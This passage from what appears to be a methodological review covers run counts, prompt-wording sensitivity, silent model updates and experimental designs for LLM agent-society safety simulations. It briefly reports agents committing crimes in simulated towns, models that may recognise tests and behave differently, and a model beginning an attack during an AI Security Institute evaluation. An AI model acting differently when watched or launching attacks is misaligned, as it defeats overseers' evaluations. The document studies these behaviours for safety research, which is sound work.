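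The guarantee also depends on who runs the software. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and had one host the system that refused crimes. When they programmed the host to skip the check for its own agents, 71 crimes went through in five runs. When every organisation checked the others' actions, no crimes went through despite the same cheating. The researchers designed the checking system they were testing, but they present these zeros as a consequence of its design, not a discovery. They did not test whether an attacker could break it.

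### Conditions nobody simulated

An upper bound applies only to the condition that produced the runs. Another 299 crime-free runs of the all-Claude world would put its crime rate below 1%, but they would not cover the mixed world, where Claude agents did break the rules. If a harm occurs only with a different set of neighbours, a new tool or a food shortage, its rate in runs without that trigger is zero, and adding more of those runs will not reveal it.

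Kaur lists three requirements for inferring safety in deployment from a test: enough trials, test conditions that represent deployment, and behaviour that generalises beyond the cases tested. More runs help only with the first. Attackers make the second especially hard to meet, because they look for conditions the developers left out. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case every additional run of the same town has the same bias.

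## Prompt wording, model versions and other variation that seeds do not cover

Running the same simulated town more times gives a more precise estimate for that town, with its prompts and model version. It doesn't show how the results would have changed if the researcher had written the agents' profiles as a list instead of a paragraph, or had started a month later, after the provider had replaced the model. Most studies keep such choices the same in every run, so the standard deviation between runs can't reflect them, however much they affect the results.

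### One persona in three formats

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such choices in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents play ten rounds, and in each round they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

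The prompt gave each agent the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times, with both agents in a run using the same version. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the prose. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

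In October the same team published fuller results, with almost the same gaps, in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives changes in the cooperation rate in percentage points. The last column shows the largest difference between any two ways of presenting the history of earlier rounds.

| Model | Prose to list | Prose to table | Format of the history |
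|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 | 3 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 | 14 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 | 1 (not significant) |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose prompt and 23.0% with the list prompt. A researcher who used only one of these prompts would have reported either almost universal cooperation or widespread defection, with 30 runs to support the result.

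The three texts differ slightly in meaning. In the prose, "staying competitive" comes at the end of a sentence, while in the list it is a separate instruction. But the table includes that instruction too, and GPT-5.2 agents given the table cooperated about 97% of the time, so this wording alone can't explain why agents given the list defected.

The researchers also described the same payoffs in moral terms, as a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player. This raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard description, so cooperation under the standard description was at most 80.7%. But in the persona experiment, which also used the standard terms "cooperate" and "defect", agents with the prose persona reached 98.2%. The two experiments seem to have explained the rules in different words. If this explains the gap, an incidental difference in wording changed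 cooperation by at least 17 points, nearly as much as the deliberate change to moral language.

Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted these results. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs, including one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move. Against the programs, switching from prose to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Switching from prose to table changed it by 59 points against the programs but by only 1 point between agents.

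### A social network with 100 agents

The second simulation in both papers is a social network where 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent has a fixed opinion. Over 15 rounds, agents can post, repost, reply or stay silent, and they see only recent posts from their neighbours in the network.

The researchers measured whether this produced an echo chamber, in which agents mostly respond to others on their own side. The *same-group share* is the fraction of reposts and replies that go to an agent with a similar opinion. *Assortativity* compares this fraction with what it would be if agents ignored opinions. It is 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete separation.

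In the first paper, Ye and colleagues compared three networks with increasing homophily, meaning that links between like-minded agents were more common. With GPT-5.2, the same-group share was 46.2%, 54.2% and 53.8% from the least to the most homophilous network, and assortativity was 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287.

The same-group share ranged from 69.0% when opponents of regulation were given the most connections to 75.9% when supporters were. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. Giving agents a longer memory or making them active more often had no significant effect.

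These networks differed in more than the researchers intended. The researchers built the four networks in the second comparison to have about the same homophily as the middle network in the first, yet the same-group share was at least 69% in all four, compared with 54.2% in the middle network. That gap of about 15 points is larger than the 8 points attributed to homophily in the first comparison. Each condition seems to have used one network for all 30 runs. If so, the network is like a single spot in Hurlbert's lake, and more runs on it can't separate the effect of homophily from the peculiarities of that network.

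Two of the results for GPT-5.2 also changed between the papers. In October, more active agents raised assortativity by 0.068, while longer feeds raised it by 0.001. The 95% interval for the feed effect (−0.018 to 0.021) excludes the earlier estimate of 0.030. The earlier result may have been due to chance, since the team had not corrected it for multiple comparisons. A change in the code, the network or the model behind the name "gpt-5.2" could also explain the difference.

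The October paper added a test of how the prompt presents each agent's profile. With GPT-5.2, rewriting the profile from bullets to prose, with the opinion in words instead of a number, lowered assortativity by 0.194, more than the 0.145 difference between the least and most homophilous networks in the earlier paper. The agents still chose the same type of action in 99.7% of decisions, but they often responded to different people.

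### Matching the tests to the claim

Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind it. Their taxonomy, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), lists 13 kinds of choice a researcher could vary. Eight change the simulation itself, and five change only how the prompt presents it.

| Group | Choices to vary |
|---|---|
| Agent | The model and its settings, the agent's profile, its beliefs and reasoning, its memory |
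| Interaction | Who can act and when, how an intervention works |
| System | The network and environment, the size and make-up of the population |
| Presentation | Text format, order of instructions, wording, display of past events, sequence of interactions |

How many of these variations a study should test depends first on its claim. An *exploratory probe* only illustrates a possible dynamic, so it need only show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, one seed or one model. A *mechanism claim* explains why something happens, so it must hold under reasonable changes to the agents, their interactions and their environment. A *policy claim*, for example that a moderation rule would work on a real platform, needs the most extensive tests. More testing is also needed when the simulation is open-ended or the stakes are high.

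An "audit card" turns this into five steps:

1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it, such as an effect in the same direction.
2. List the choices to vary, and decide for each whether it corresponds to something meaningful in the situation the simulation represents.
3. Record the alternatives, models, number of runs and criteria before seeing results.
4. Report how much each change affected the outcome, with its uncertainty.
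5. Classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

The second step determines how to interpret a change. If echo chambers form only in homophilous networks, the claim is limited to such networks, because real networks also differ in homophily. But real people have no equivalent of bullet points in a prompt, so the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is sensitive to implementation. The team judged the echo chamber claim limited in scope in its first paper but inconclusive in its second, which varied the strength of the pattern without testing it against a fixed criterion for when an echo chamber exists.

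This step involves judgement. The researchers treat the agents' activity level as an implementation detail, although how often people post could plausibly affect a real echo chamber. A team with an unwelcome result might be tempted to call a choice meaningful afterwards, and so present a fragile finding as one of limited scope. Recording the classification in advance prevents this.

Ye and colleagues also answer objections. One is that every empirical method is sensitive to some choices. They agree, but point out that other fields have developed standard checks for this, such as rerunning an analysis under many reasonable specifications. Another is that simulations should only generate hypotheses, because language models aren't human. They reply that researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies, and that Ye and colleagues' standard is strictest for those uses.

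The third objection, cost, is the hardest to answer. Testing one alternative for each of the 13 choices, with 30 runs of each version on each of four models, would take 1,680 runs including the baselines. At $17 for a three-day run of CoordX World, this would cost about $29,000 and still miss effects that appear only when two choices change together.

The researchers respond that modest claims need fewer tests and that a team can focus on the choices closest to its proposed mechanism, as long as it lists what it left untested. This is reasonable but has limits because, as they stress, nobody can tell which choices matter without testing them. In their own results, a bulleted list mattered more than a moral description of the game, which few people would have guessed.

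### Ranking the design decisions

Another approach is to vary many choices at once. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated social network 595 times and randomised seven design decisions: the model, the number of agents (64 to 4,096), the type of network, its homophily, the mix of personas, the presence of a biased news account, and whether agents could see their own earlier survey answers. The researchers used four small open models that they had trained further on social media posts, and also included 72 runs with one of these models before that training. Each run had 2,500 steps, with an opinion survey every 250.

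For each decision they calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the total variance in an outcome that the decision accounts for by itself.

| Outcome | Largest share | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| How easily a classifier identifies the text as AI-written | Model, 27% | Seeing own answers, 26% |
| Change in consensus | Model, 9% | Seeing own answers, 3% |
| How often agents change their opinion | Number of agents, 23% | Model, 20% |
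| Change in assortativity | Homophily, 9% | Number of agents, 4% |

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues conclude that the model matters most. It ranks first for two outcomes, though only narrowly for one of them. It ranks second, behind population size, for how often agents change their opinion, but the researchers think their survey method inflated the effect of population size. The news account had no measurable effect.

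The shares are small for consensus and assortativity, so most of the variance came from other sources, including chance and combinations of decisions. There were only 595 runs for 1,024 possible combinations, so few combinations could have been repeated often enough to separate their effects from chance.

The effects of some decisions did depend on other decisions. Letting agents see their own survey answers raised the change in consensus by 0.10 with Qwen, 0.08 with Llama and 0.04 with Gemma, but did not alter it with Minitaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments. The effect on conformity depended on population size instead. Among agents that changed their opinion, seeing their own answers raised the share that adopted the majority view by 7.5 points with 1,024 agents and by 6.4 with 4,096, but had no clear effect with 64 or 256. A pilot with 64 agents would therefore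 not have clearly shown the effect on conformity.

### The same name, another model

Researchers usually can't keep a rented model fixed, even if they never change the prompt. Providers sell models under two kinds of name. A *snapshot* name, usually dated, refers to one fixed version. An *alias*, such as "gpt-5", refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. For example, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

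A study of nine providers found that all offered versioned model names, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. Even using a snapshot name may not hold everything constant, because providers can change the hidden instructions, safety filters or routing around a model without changing its name. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on the server was the one described in the provider's safety documents. Setting a seed or a temperature of 0 does not prevent the provider from replacing the model.

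The best-known early evidence is from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. These were openly different versions, so the finding mainly matters for people who specified only the product name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

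The most systematic measurements come from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They monitored 189 endpoints, each a model on a particular provider's servers, for up to several months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly because of rounding, so the researchers looked for shifts much larger than the usual fluctuation.

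Monitoring detected 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a two-month study using one endpoint would have about a 13% chance of encountering a change. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and no provider confirmed what had happened.

The rate also varied widely between providers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no detected changes in a combined 6.9 years, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 per year by the rule of three. Open models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, so they were no more stable when someone else hosted them.

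One of the stable endpoints was a GPT-4o snapshot dated 6 August 2024, which Chauvin's team monitored from June to December 2025. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an experiment with the same snapshot gave opposite results in May and June 2026. A measure of how strongly two preferences influenced each other averaged 1.18 over eight repeats in May and was exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight values of exactly zero, and it is hard to distinguish the two without a record of the token probabilities.

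### After a model is retired

A model's retirement is easier to notice than a silent update, but it does more damage to replication. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, for example, had to replace the Grok model used in Emergence World with a newer one. Emergence AI still has the original simulation software, and Akkil and colleagues note that they can switch off the live weather, news and internet access to make runs more repeatable. But unless someone has kept access to the old model, not even Emergence AI can run the original Grok world again to collect more evidence about how often it collapses.

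Researchers have several ways to prepare for changes and retirement, and each preserves something different.

| Remedy | What it preserves | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot | The version, while the provider offers it | Almost free, but doesn't cover filters or hidden instructions, and ends with retirement |
| Open model on the researcher's own computers | The ability to add runs indefinitely | Hardware and time, and the results may not apply to commercial models |
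| Full logs of prompts and outputs | The evidence from past runs | Cheap storage, but no new runs |
| Old and new versions side by side | A measured difference between versions | Many extra runs, and only possible before retirement |

In every study, it is worth pinning a model snapshot and recording the dates of all runs. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks for model changes would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for a test based on exam questions. These checks work only where the provider reveals token probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. Elsewhere, researchers can repeat a short fixed test before each batch of runs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies use a similar check to block a model update until it meets set standards.

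An open model gives the strongest guarantee, but running it takes time. Each run by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used a data-centre graphics processor for 2 to 11 hours, even with small models. At that rate, 595 runs take between 1,190 and 6,545 processor-hours.

If a run's logs contain every prompt in full, a researcher can send the same prompts to a newer model and compare its next actions with those of the original model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of an attack that a model began during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Newer Claude models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for the original model. In a replay, the newer model reacts to a situation that the original model helped to create, so the results can't show what kind of town the newer model would produce from the start.

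Running both versions side by side answers that question. For crime in CoordX World, detecting a halving between versions would again take about 35 runs of each, or roughly $1,170. Testing whether a safeguard works equally well with both versions costs more because it compares two differences. Detecting a change of the same size in the safeguard's effect would take about 69 runs in each of four combinations (each version with and without the safeguard), or about $4,600.

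### Three sources of variance

The result of a run can be written as a sum of four parts:

result = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the wording + chance in that run

Let V_M, V_W and V_R be the variances of the last three parts. If a study uses a models, b wordings for each model and n runs for each wording, the variance of its overall average is

V_M/a + V_W/(ab) + V_R/(abn)

The number of runs per wording, n, appears only in the last term, so running more seeds reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance within a configuration.

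Suppose the cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 20 points between models, 30 between wordings and 20 between runs. The 30 points for wordings is realistic for the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Across the three persona formats, the standard deviation of the average cooperation rate was 43 points for GPT-5.2, 41 for Claude, 21 for Gemini and 4 for DeepSeek. Averaging the four variances gives a standard deviation of about 32 points.

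| Models | Wordings per model | Runs per wording | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 37.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 36.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 90 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 360 | 13.3 |

Going from 30 to 300 runs with one model and one wording barely changes the standard error. A paper with 30 such runs would normally report a standard error of 20/√30, or 3.7 points. That is correct for the one configuration it tested, but the uncertainty about models and wordings in general is ten times as large. (The formula assumes that each model gets its own random sample of reasonable wordings. If all models share the same three, an unusual wording can distort every model's result in the same direction.)

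Comparing two conditions removes part of this problem. If a town with a fine and a town without one use the same model and prompt, any general tendency of that model to steal affects both towns and cancels out. But the effect of the fine may differ between models, and the comparison doesn't remove that difference. In the social network simulation, letting agents see their own answers changed consensus with Qwen but not with Minitaur, and more runs with Qwen alone would not have shown this difference.

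### From four models to "AI agents"

For a claim about AI agents in general, each model counts as one observation. Switching from prose to a list lowered cooperation by 75, 78, 36 and 1 points in the four models that Ye and colleagues tested. The average is 47, but the 95% interval calculated from these four numbers extends from an increase of 10 points to an impossible decrease of more than 100. Although the 240 runs behind the comparison leave no doubt that the format matters for some models, four models are too few to establish its average effect across models.

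The effect can even change direction from one model to another. When the team rewrote the profiles in the social network from bullet points to prose, the same-group share fell by 5.1 points with GPT-5.2 and 2.3 with Gemini, but rose by 1.0 with Claude and 7.2 with DeepSeek. The average is a rise of 0.2 points, which is smaller than the change in any single model.

Agreement among four models is also weak evidence about models in general. If all four pass a safety test, up to 53% of models could still fail it, by the same calculation as for four clean runs. This calculation assumes a random sample, but researchers usually pick well-known models, which may share training data and methods. The population of models also changes as companies release new ones and retire old ones.

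Testing four models is enough to refute a general claim, such as that persona format doesn't matter, and can show that a result isn't peculiar to one company's model. Ye and colleagues ask for evidence from several leading models before anyone makes claims about "LLM agents", and they warn that a small set can miss a weakness. For example, a team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that switching from prose to a list was harmless.

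Many safety decisions don't require a general claim. A company that plans to deploy one snapshot with one set of prompts needs to know how that configuration behaves, and a study with a single model can show this. The company would have to repeat at least part of the study whenever it changes the model or rewrites the prompts.

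## Getting more from a small number of expensive runs

A three-day run of CoordX World with ten agents costs $17, so a team with $1,700 can afford 100 runs. *APS*, which proposes a cheaper method for very large populations, notes that the cost of a full simulation grows in proportion to both its length and its population. The same $1,700 would therefore pay for about 20 ten-agent runs of 15 days, or for 50 three-day runs with 20 agents. The team could also spread the 100 runs over ten wordings of the prompt or four models.

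Longer runs are worth the money if the claim is about late events, since three-day runs provide no data on a town's second week, however many there are. Larger populations are worth it if the claim is about larger populations. For a claim about ten-agent towns, it is usually better to add runs. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, ten runs of ten agents estimate the share of agents that steal with about half the variance of five runs of 20 agents, at the same cost.

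### Dividing the money between wordings and runs

If a claim should hold for many wordings of the prompt, the team has to choose between new wordings and repeat runs. Suppose it tests b wordings and runs each one n times. Preparing and checking a wording costs c_W, and a run costs c_R. With V_W and V_R as the variances between wordings and between runs, the overall average has a variance of (V_W + V_R/n)/b, and the study costs b(c_W + n·c_R). For a given budget, the variance is lowest when

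n = √[(V_R / V_W) × (c_W / c_R)]

This formula does not depend on the budget, so a team with more money should test more wordings and keep the number of runs per wording the same.

In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 30 points between wordings and 20 between runs. If each wording costs $150 in staff time, the formula gives √[(400/900) × (150/17)], or about two runs per wording. The table shows what $1,700 buys under different plans.

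| Wordings | Runs of each | Cost | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | $1,697 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 10 | $1,600 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 2 | $1,656 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 1 | $1,670 | 11.4 |

The last two plans are almost equally good, so the number of wordings matters little as long as the team doesn't spend every run on one. With two runs per wording, the team can also estimate how much of the variation is due to chance, which it can't do with single runs. For a comparison between conditions, V_W is the variance of the effect across wordings. For a claim about one fixed deployment, V_W is irrelevant and the whole budget should go into runs.

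*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which studies model answers that stand in for people's reactions to a product, finds that five to ten repeated answers per unit remove much of the noise. That many repeats make sense when the alternative is an experiment on people, but less sense when each repeat is a simulated town that costs $17 to run.

### Pairing runs by seed

If two towns get the same random numbers, some of the luck should cancel when a researcher subtracts one result from the other. This is the idea behind *common random numbers*, a technique from the 1950s. For results X and Y,

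Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

so pairing helps to the extent that seeds that produce a high result in one condition also do so in the other.

Pairing runs by seed can make estimates much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, in which a learning program set taxes. The seed fixed all the randomness, including that in the learning. Over 22 seeds, the paired results had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. Under one of the objectives, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Matching the precision of the paired estimate would take about 20 times as many independent runs.

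Hyland-Wood and colleagues also paired their runs. In their second study, both punishment conditions used the same five seeds. For each seed, the number of crimes in the signed-record condition minus the number in the witness condition was +102, +21, −33, −34 and −63. The standard deviation of these differences is 65. Differences between unrelated runs with the same variances would be expected to have a standard deviation of √(409 + 2,698), or about 56, so pairing did not make the comparison more precise.

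Five pairs are too few to show whether pairing made the comparison more or less precise. The correlation between the paired counts was −0.55, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to 0.65, which includes zero. The set-up should also produce a correlation near zero, because the seeds did not control the model, which determines nearly everything that happens in the town. If the true correlation is zero, a paired analysis only loses information, because it estimates the variance from five differences instead of ten runs. The 95% interval for the effect of the record is 82 fewer crimes to 80 more in the paired analysis, compared with 65 fewer to 62 more when the runs are treated as independent.

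Reusing a seed can fail even without a language model, since one extra draw shifts every later number to a different decision. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, solved this for disease simulations by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers, moving every stream to a known position at each time step, and assigning each agent a fixed place in each stream. One agent's death then leaves the other agents' numbers unchanged. In some applications, this cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) ties each number to an event, such as one agent contacting another at a given time. Either method would keep the random numbers in a town's world engine matched across runs, but the language model's choices would still differ.

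To align the random draws too, the researcher has to control how the models sample tokens. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used the same random noise to draw each token from two models. On three benchmarks, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions than with independent noise. This works with open models that share a vocabulary. In a simulated town, the benefit would probably fade once the two runs' prompts differ, because the same noise would then apply to different sentences.

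Jin and Gao (2026), in *Gradient Estimation for LLM-Embedded Simulation Optimization*, couple whole actions instead. Suppose an agent would steal, work or recharge with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% in a town without a fine, and 10%, 60% and 30% in a town with one. Independent draws give the same action in both towns 41% of the time. The probabilities overlap by 10 + 50 + 30 = 90 percentage points, so a joint draw can give the same action 90% of the time while each agent still follows its own probabilities. The method needs those probabilities, which an ordinary request for one action doesn't return. It also only makes disagreements less frequent, and a single theft can still cause the two towns to diverge.

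### Branching from a saved state

A more practical way to expose two runs to the same chance events is to have them share a history up to a chosen point. The researcher saves a town's complete state at that point, makes copies, changes one thing in half of them and lets them all continue. *WhatIf* (2026) describes software that does this for agent simulations by saving the agents' positions, decisions, messages and prompt histories after every round.

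Branching suits causal questions about a particular moment. For example, to test whether arson provoked Kade's thefts from Flora in Emergence World, Emergence AI could have saved the town just before the thefts, then run 20 unchanged copies and 20 in which Kade's home still stood and nobody remembered a fire. If Kade stole much more often in the unchanged copies, the arson would probably be the cause.

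Branches are also cheaper than full runs. If each day of a three-day CoordX World run costs the same, 40 branches that start after day two would cost about $238, including the two days they share, while 40 full runs would cost $680.

Zhang and colleagues built branching into their framework and attribute every difference between two branches to what the researcher scheduled after the fork. This attribution is valid only if the model's outputs are reproducible. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares matched branches of coding agents, had no sampling seed to control and found that the difference between the two branches in a pair could change sign. It therefore repeats the unstable cases and keeps every result, including the inconsistent ones. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) also requires repeats and warns that a fork does not by itself establish a cause.

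The main weakness is that all 40 branches share one past. They can show precisely what the fire did to this Kade in this town, but they count as only one observation of how such quarrels develop. In a town that reached day ten with a friendlier Flora, the fire might have had no effect. Saving ten separate towns and branching each one four times also gives 40 branches. In the CoordX example, this would cost $340 instead of $238, and the extra $102 is worth paying to support any general claim.

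Researchers should also choose the moment by a rule they set beforehand, such as the first arson in each run. If they pick the most dramatic scene from the logs, it is likely to be one where chance played an unusually large part.

### Changing several things at once

A team that wants to test three safeguards might run a baseline town and one town with each safeguard. With 40 runs split evenly, each effect is estimated by comparing ten runs with the safeguard to ten baseline runs. A *factorial design* instead runs every combination of safeguards. With five runs of each of the eight combinations, each safeguard is present in 20 runs and absent from 20, so all 40 runs contribute to the estimate of each safeguard's effect. The one-at-a-time design would need 80 runs for the same precision.

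| Fine | Public record | Curfew | In the half design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | |
| No | Yes | No | |
| No | No | Yes | |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | |

A *fractional factorial design* uses only some of the combinations, such as the four marked in the table. This saves the work of building and checking the others, and it becomes essential with many factors, since ten safeguards have 1,024 combinations. The drawback is that the combined effect of two factors can be mistaken for the effect of a third. Suppose the fine and the record together prevent far more theft than their separate effects would suggest. Among the four marked combinations, the only one with both has no curfew, so the curfew will look harmful even if it does nothing.

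Combined effects are also harder to detect. In the full design, the estimate of how much the record changes the fine's effect has twice the standard error of the estimate of the fine's effect, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many runs. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues looked for combined effects in their 595 social network simulations, but they tested so many effects that they accepted only p-values of 0.001 or less.

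In CoordX World, a two-by-two factorial design could separate the effect of the signed record from that of the prompt's promise of certain proof. Two of the four conditions already exist. However, Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that pairing witnesses with the promise of certain proof would make the prompt untrue.

### Looking at results before the end

Testing after every few runs and stopping once the result is significant can save money, but it makes false positives more likely. If a team tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, it has a 14% chance of a false positive. With ten batches the chance is 19%, and it keeps rising with more tests.

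A *group sequential design* allows for the looks in advance. For five looks, one standard plan requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time. The maximum number of runs rises by about 23%, so a comparison that needed 35 runs per condition would need up to 43. But if the effect is large, the study may stop after nine. (The thresholds assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for nine skewed crime counts.)

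Other tests remain valid no matter when the researcher stops adding runs. Suppose a team wants to show that fewer than 20% of towns collapse, and suspects that the true rate is 5%. It starts with a score of 1. Each town that survives multiplies the score by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each collapse multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. If the true rate is 20% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the score after every run and stop when it reaches 20.

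The sequential test needs 18 towns without a collapse, compared with 14 for a test with a fixed number of runs. It needs more because it lets researchers continue after a collapse. If one town collapses, the fixed test fails, but the sequential test can still succeed after 27 towns in total.

Researchers can also add runs where the answer is uncertain. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robots, continues each saved state four times, or 16 times if the result is close to the decision threshold. With only a few continuations, it uses a deliberately low estimate of the success rate so that a few lucky successes don't count as proof.

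Sequential designs save money but take longer. Five batches of Emergence World runs would take 75 days, while running everything in parallel takes 15. Studies that stop early also tend to overestimate the effect, because early runs that show a large effect by chance can cross the stopping threshold.

### Borrowing strength from other conditions

A study with six conditions and five runs of each usually estimates every average separately. A *Bayesian hierarchical model* assumes that the conditions are related and pulls each estimate towards the overall average. The weight on a condition's own data is

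w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true averages across conditions, s the standard deviation between runs and n the number of runs per condition.

If s is 10 thefts, n is 5 and τ is 5, the weight is 25/(25 + 20), or 0.56. A condition that averaged 30 thefts when the overall average was 20 would get an estimate of 25.6. If the assumptions hold, the typical error falls from 4.5 thefts to 3.3, which would take nine runs to achieve without the model. The model can also pool the estimates of s, which matters because a standard deviation from five runs is unreliable.

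Pooling is risky in safety research because it treats an unusual condition's result as partly due to chance. If one of six rules really makes towns violent, pooling will make its effect look milder. A town where the software blocks every crime does not belong in the same pool as towns that only punish crime. With only a handful of conditions, the data provide little information about τ, so the result depends on what the researcher assumed about it. It is best to publish the separate averages next to the pooled ones.

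### Cheap models and short runs

Pilots with a small model or a short run are good for finding bugs and estimating costs, but they are a poor guide to the size or even the direction of an effect. In the naming games, for example, the effect reversed with population size.

Replacing the language model is cheaper still. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* copies agents' decisions from a sample of real model answers, at a cost of a few dollars, and then simulates the society without further model calls. Across eight published simulations, its predictions of how the error would behave mostly held, but two failed where agents' responses levelled off strongly. Such a copy can help researchers decide which conditions deserve expensive runs, provided they then check it against some full runs. It can't reproduce actions that never appeared in the sampled answers, which may be the ones that matter in safety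 research.

### Does the first week predict the rest?

If a town's outcome were clear after seven days, researchers could stop there, save more than half the cost of a 15-day run and do about twice as many runs. Akkil and colleagues base their case for early warning on a similar claim, that the outcomes of their five worlds were "essentially fixed" within the first week.

The data from these five worlds can't show whether early signs predict a society's outcome, because there are simpler explanations. The Grok agents were all dead by day four, so a record of that world's first week already includes the outcome. The worlds also ran on different models or mixtures of models. If each one reliably produces its own kind of society, knowing which was used is enough to predict the outcome before the run starts. A more useful test would be whether early signs can distinguish between two towns with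 the same model and rules.

Cumulative crime curves exaggerate predictability too, because the 15-day total includes the first week. Even if daily crime counts were independent and equally variable, the seven-day and 15-day totals would have a correlation of √(7/15), or 0.68. A fair test would use the first week to predict crimes on days 8 to 15 alone.

About 29 runs of one condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the two periods. At CoordX World's prices, that many 15-day runs would cost about $2,400. But a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained, which is too much for an alarm that someone has to act on.

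Testing an alarm takes more runs. Suppose a rule fixed in advance, such as low energy reserves on day seven, catches 80% of later collapses. Estimating that figure to within 15 percentage points takes about 28 collapses. If 40% of the towns still standing after a week go on to collapse, the test needs 70 such towns and costs about $5,900. If only 10% collapse, it needs 280 towns and costs about $23,500.

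An early warning that predicts the outcome well may still not be a good substitute for it when researchers test a new rule. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* requires its own substitutes to carry all the information about the treatment's effect. A warning based on the first week would fail this condition if the rule ended feuds in the second week, because the first week would look the same with or without the rule.

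### Simulation as statistical inference

*Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a more ambitious standard. If simulations are a form of inference, it argues, they should pass the checks that statisticians apply to inference. The paper treats a simulation as a way of drawing samples from a *posterior*, which in Bayesian statistics is the range of plausible values for an unknown quantity after taking the data into account. This posterior is p(θ | E, c), where θ describes the agent population (for example, its mixture of strategies), E is the environment and c is the prompt configuration.

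The paper illustrates this with a stylised population of 25 agents whose true mixture is known. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between the estimated and true mixtures was 0.21 after one round and 0.008 after 100 rounds. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased the distance to 0.057. The results still converged precisely, but on the wrong mixture, so more data made the estimate more precise without correcting the error. For a study of agents deployed at the higher temperature, however, that mixture would be the right one.

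The proposed standard has four parts, whose costs differ enormously:

- *Posterior summary.* Publishing the whole distribution of results instead of an average costs almost nothing.
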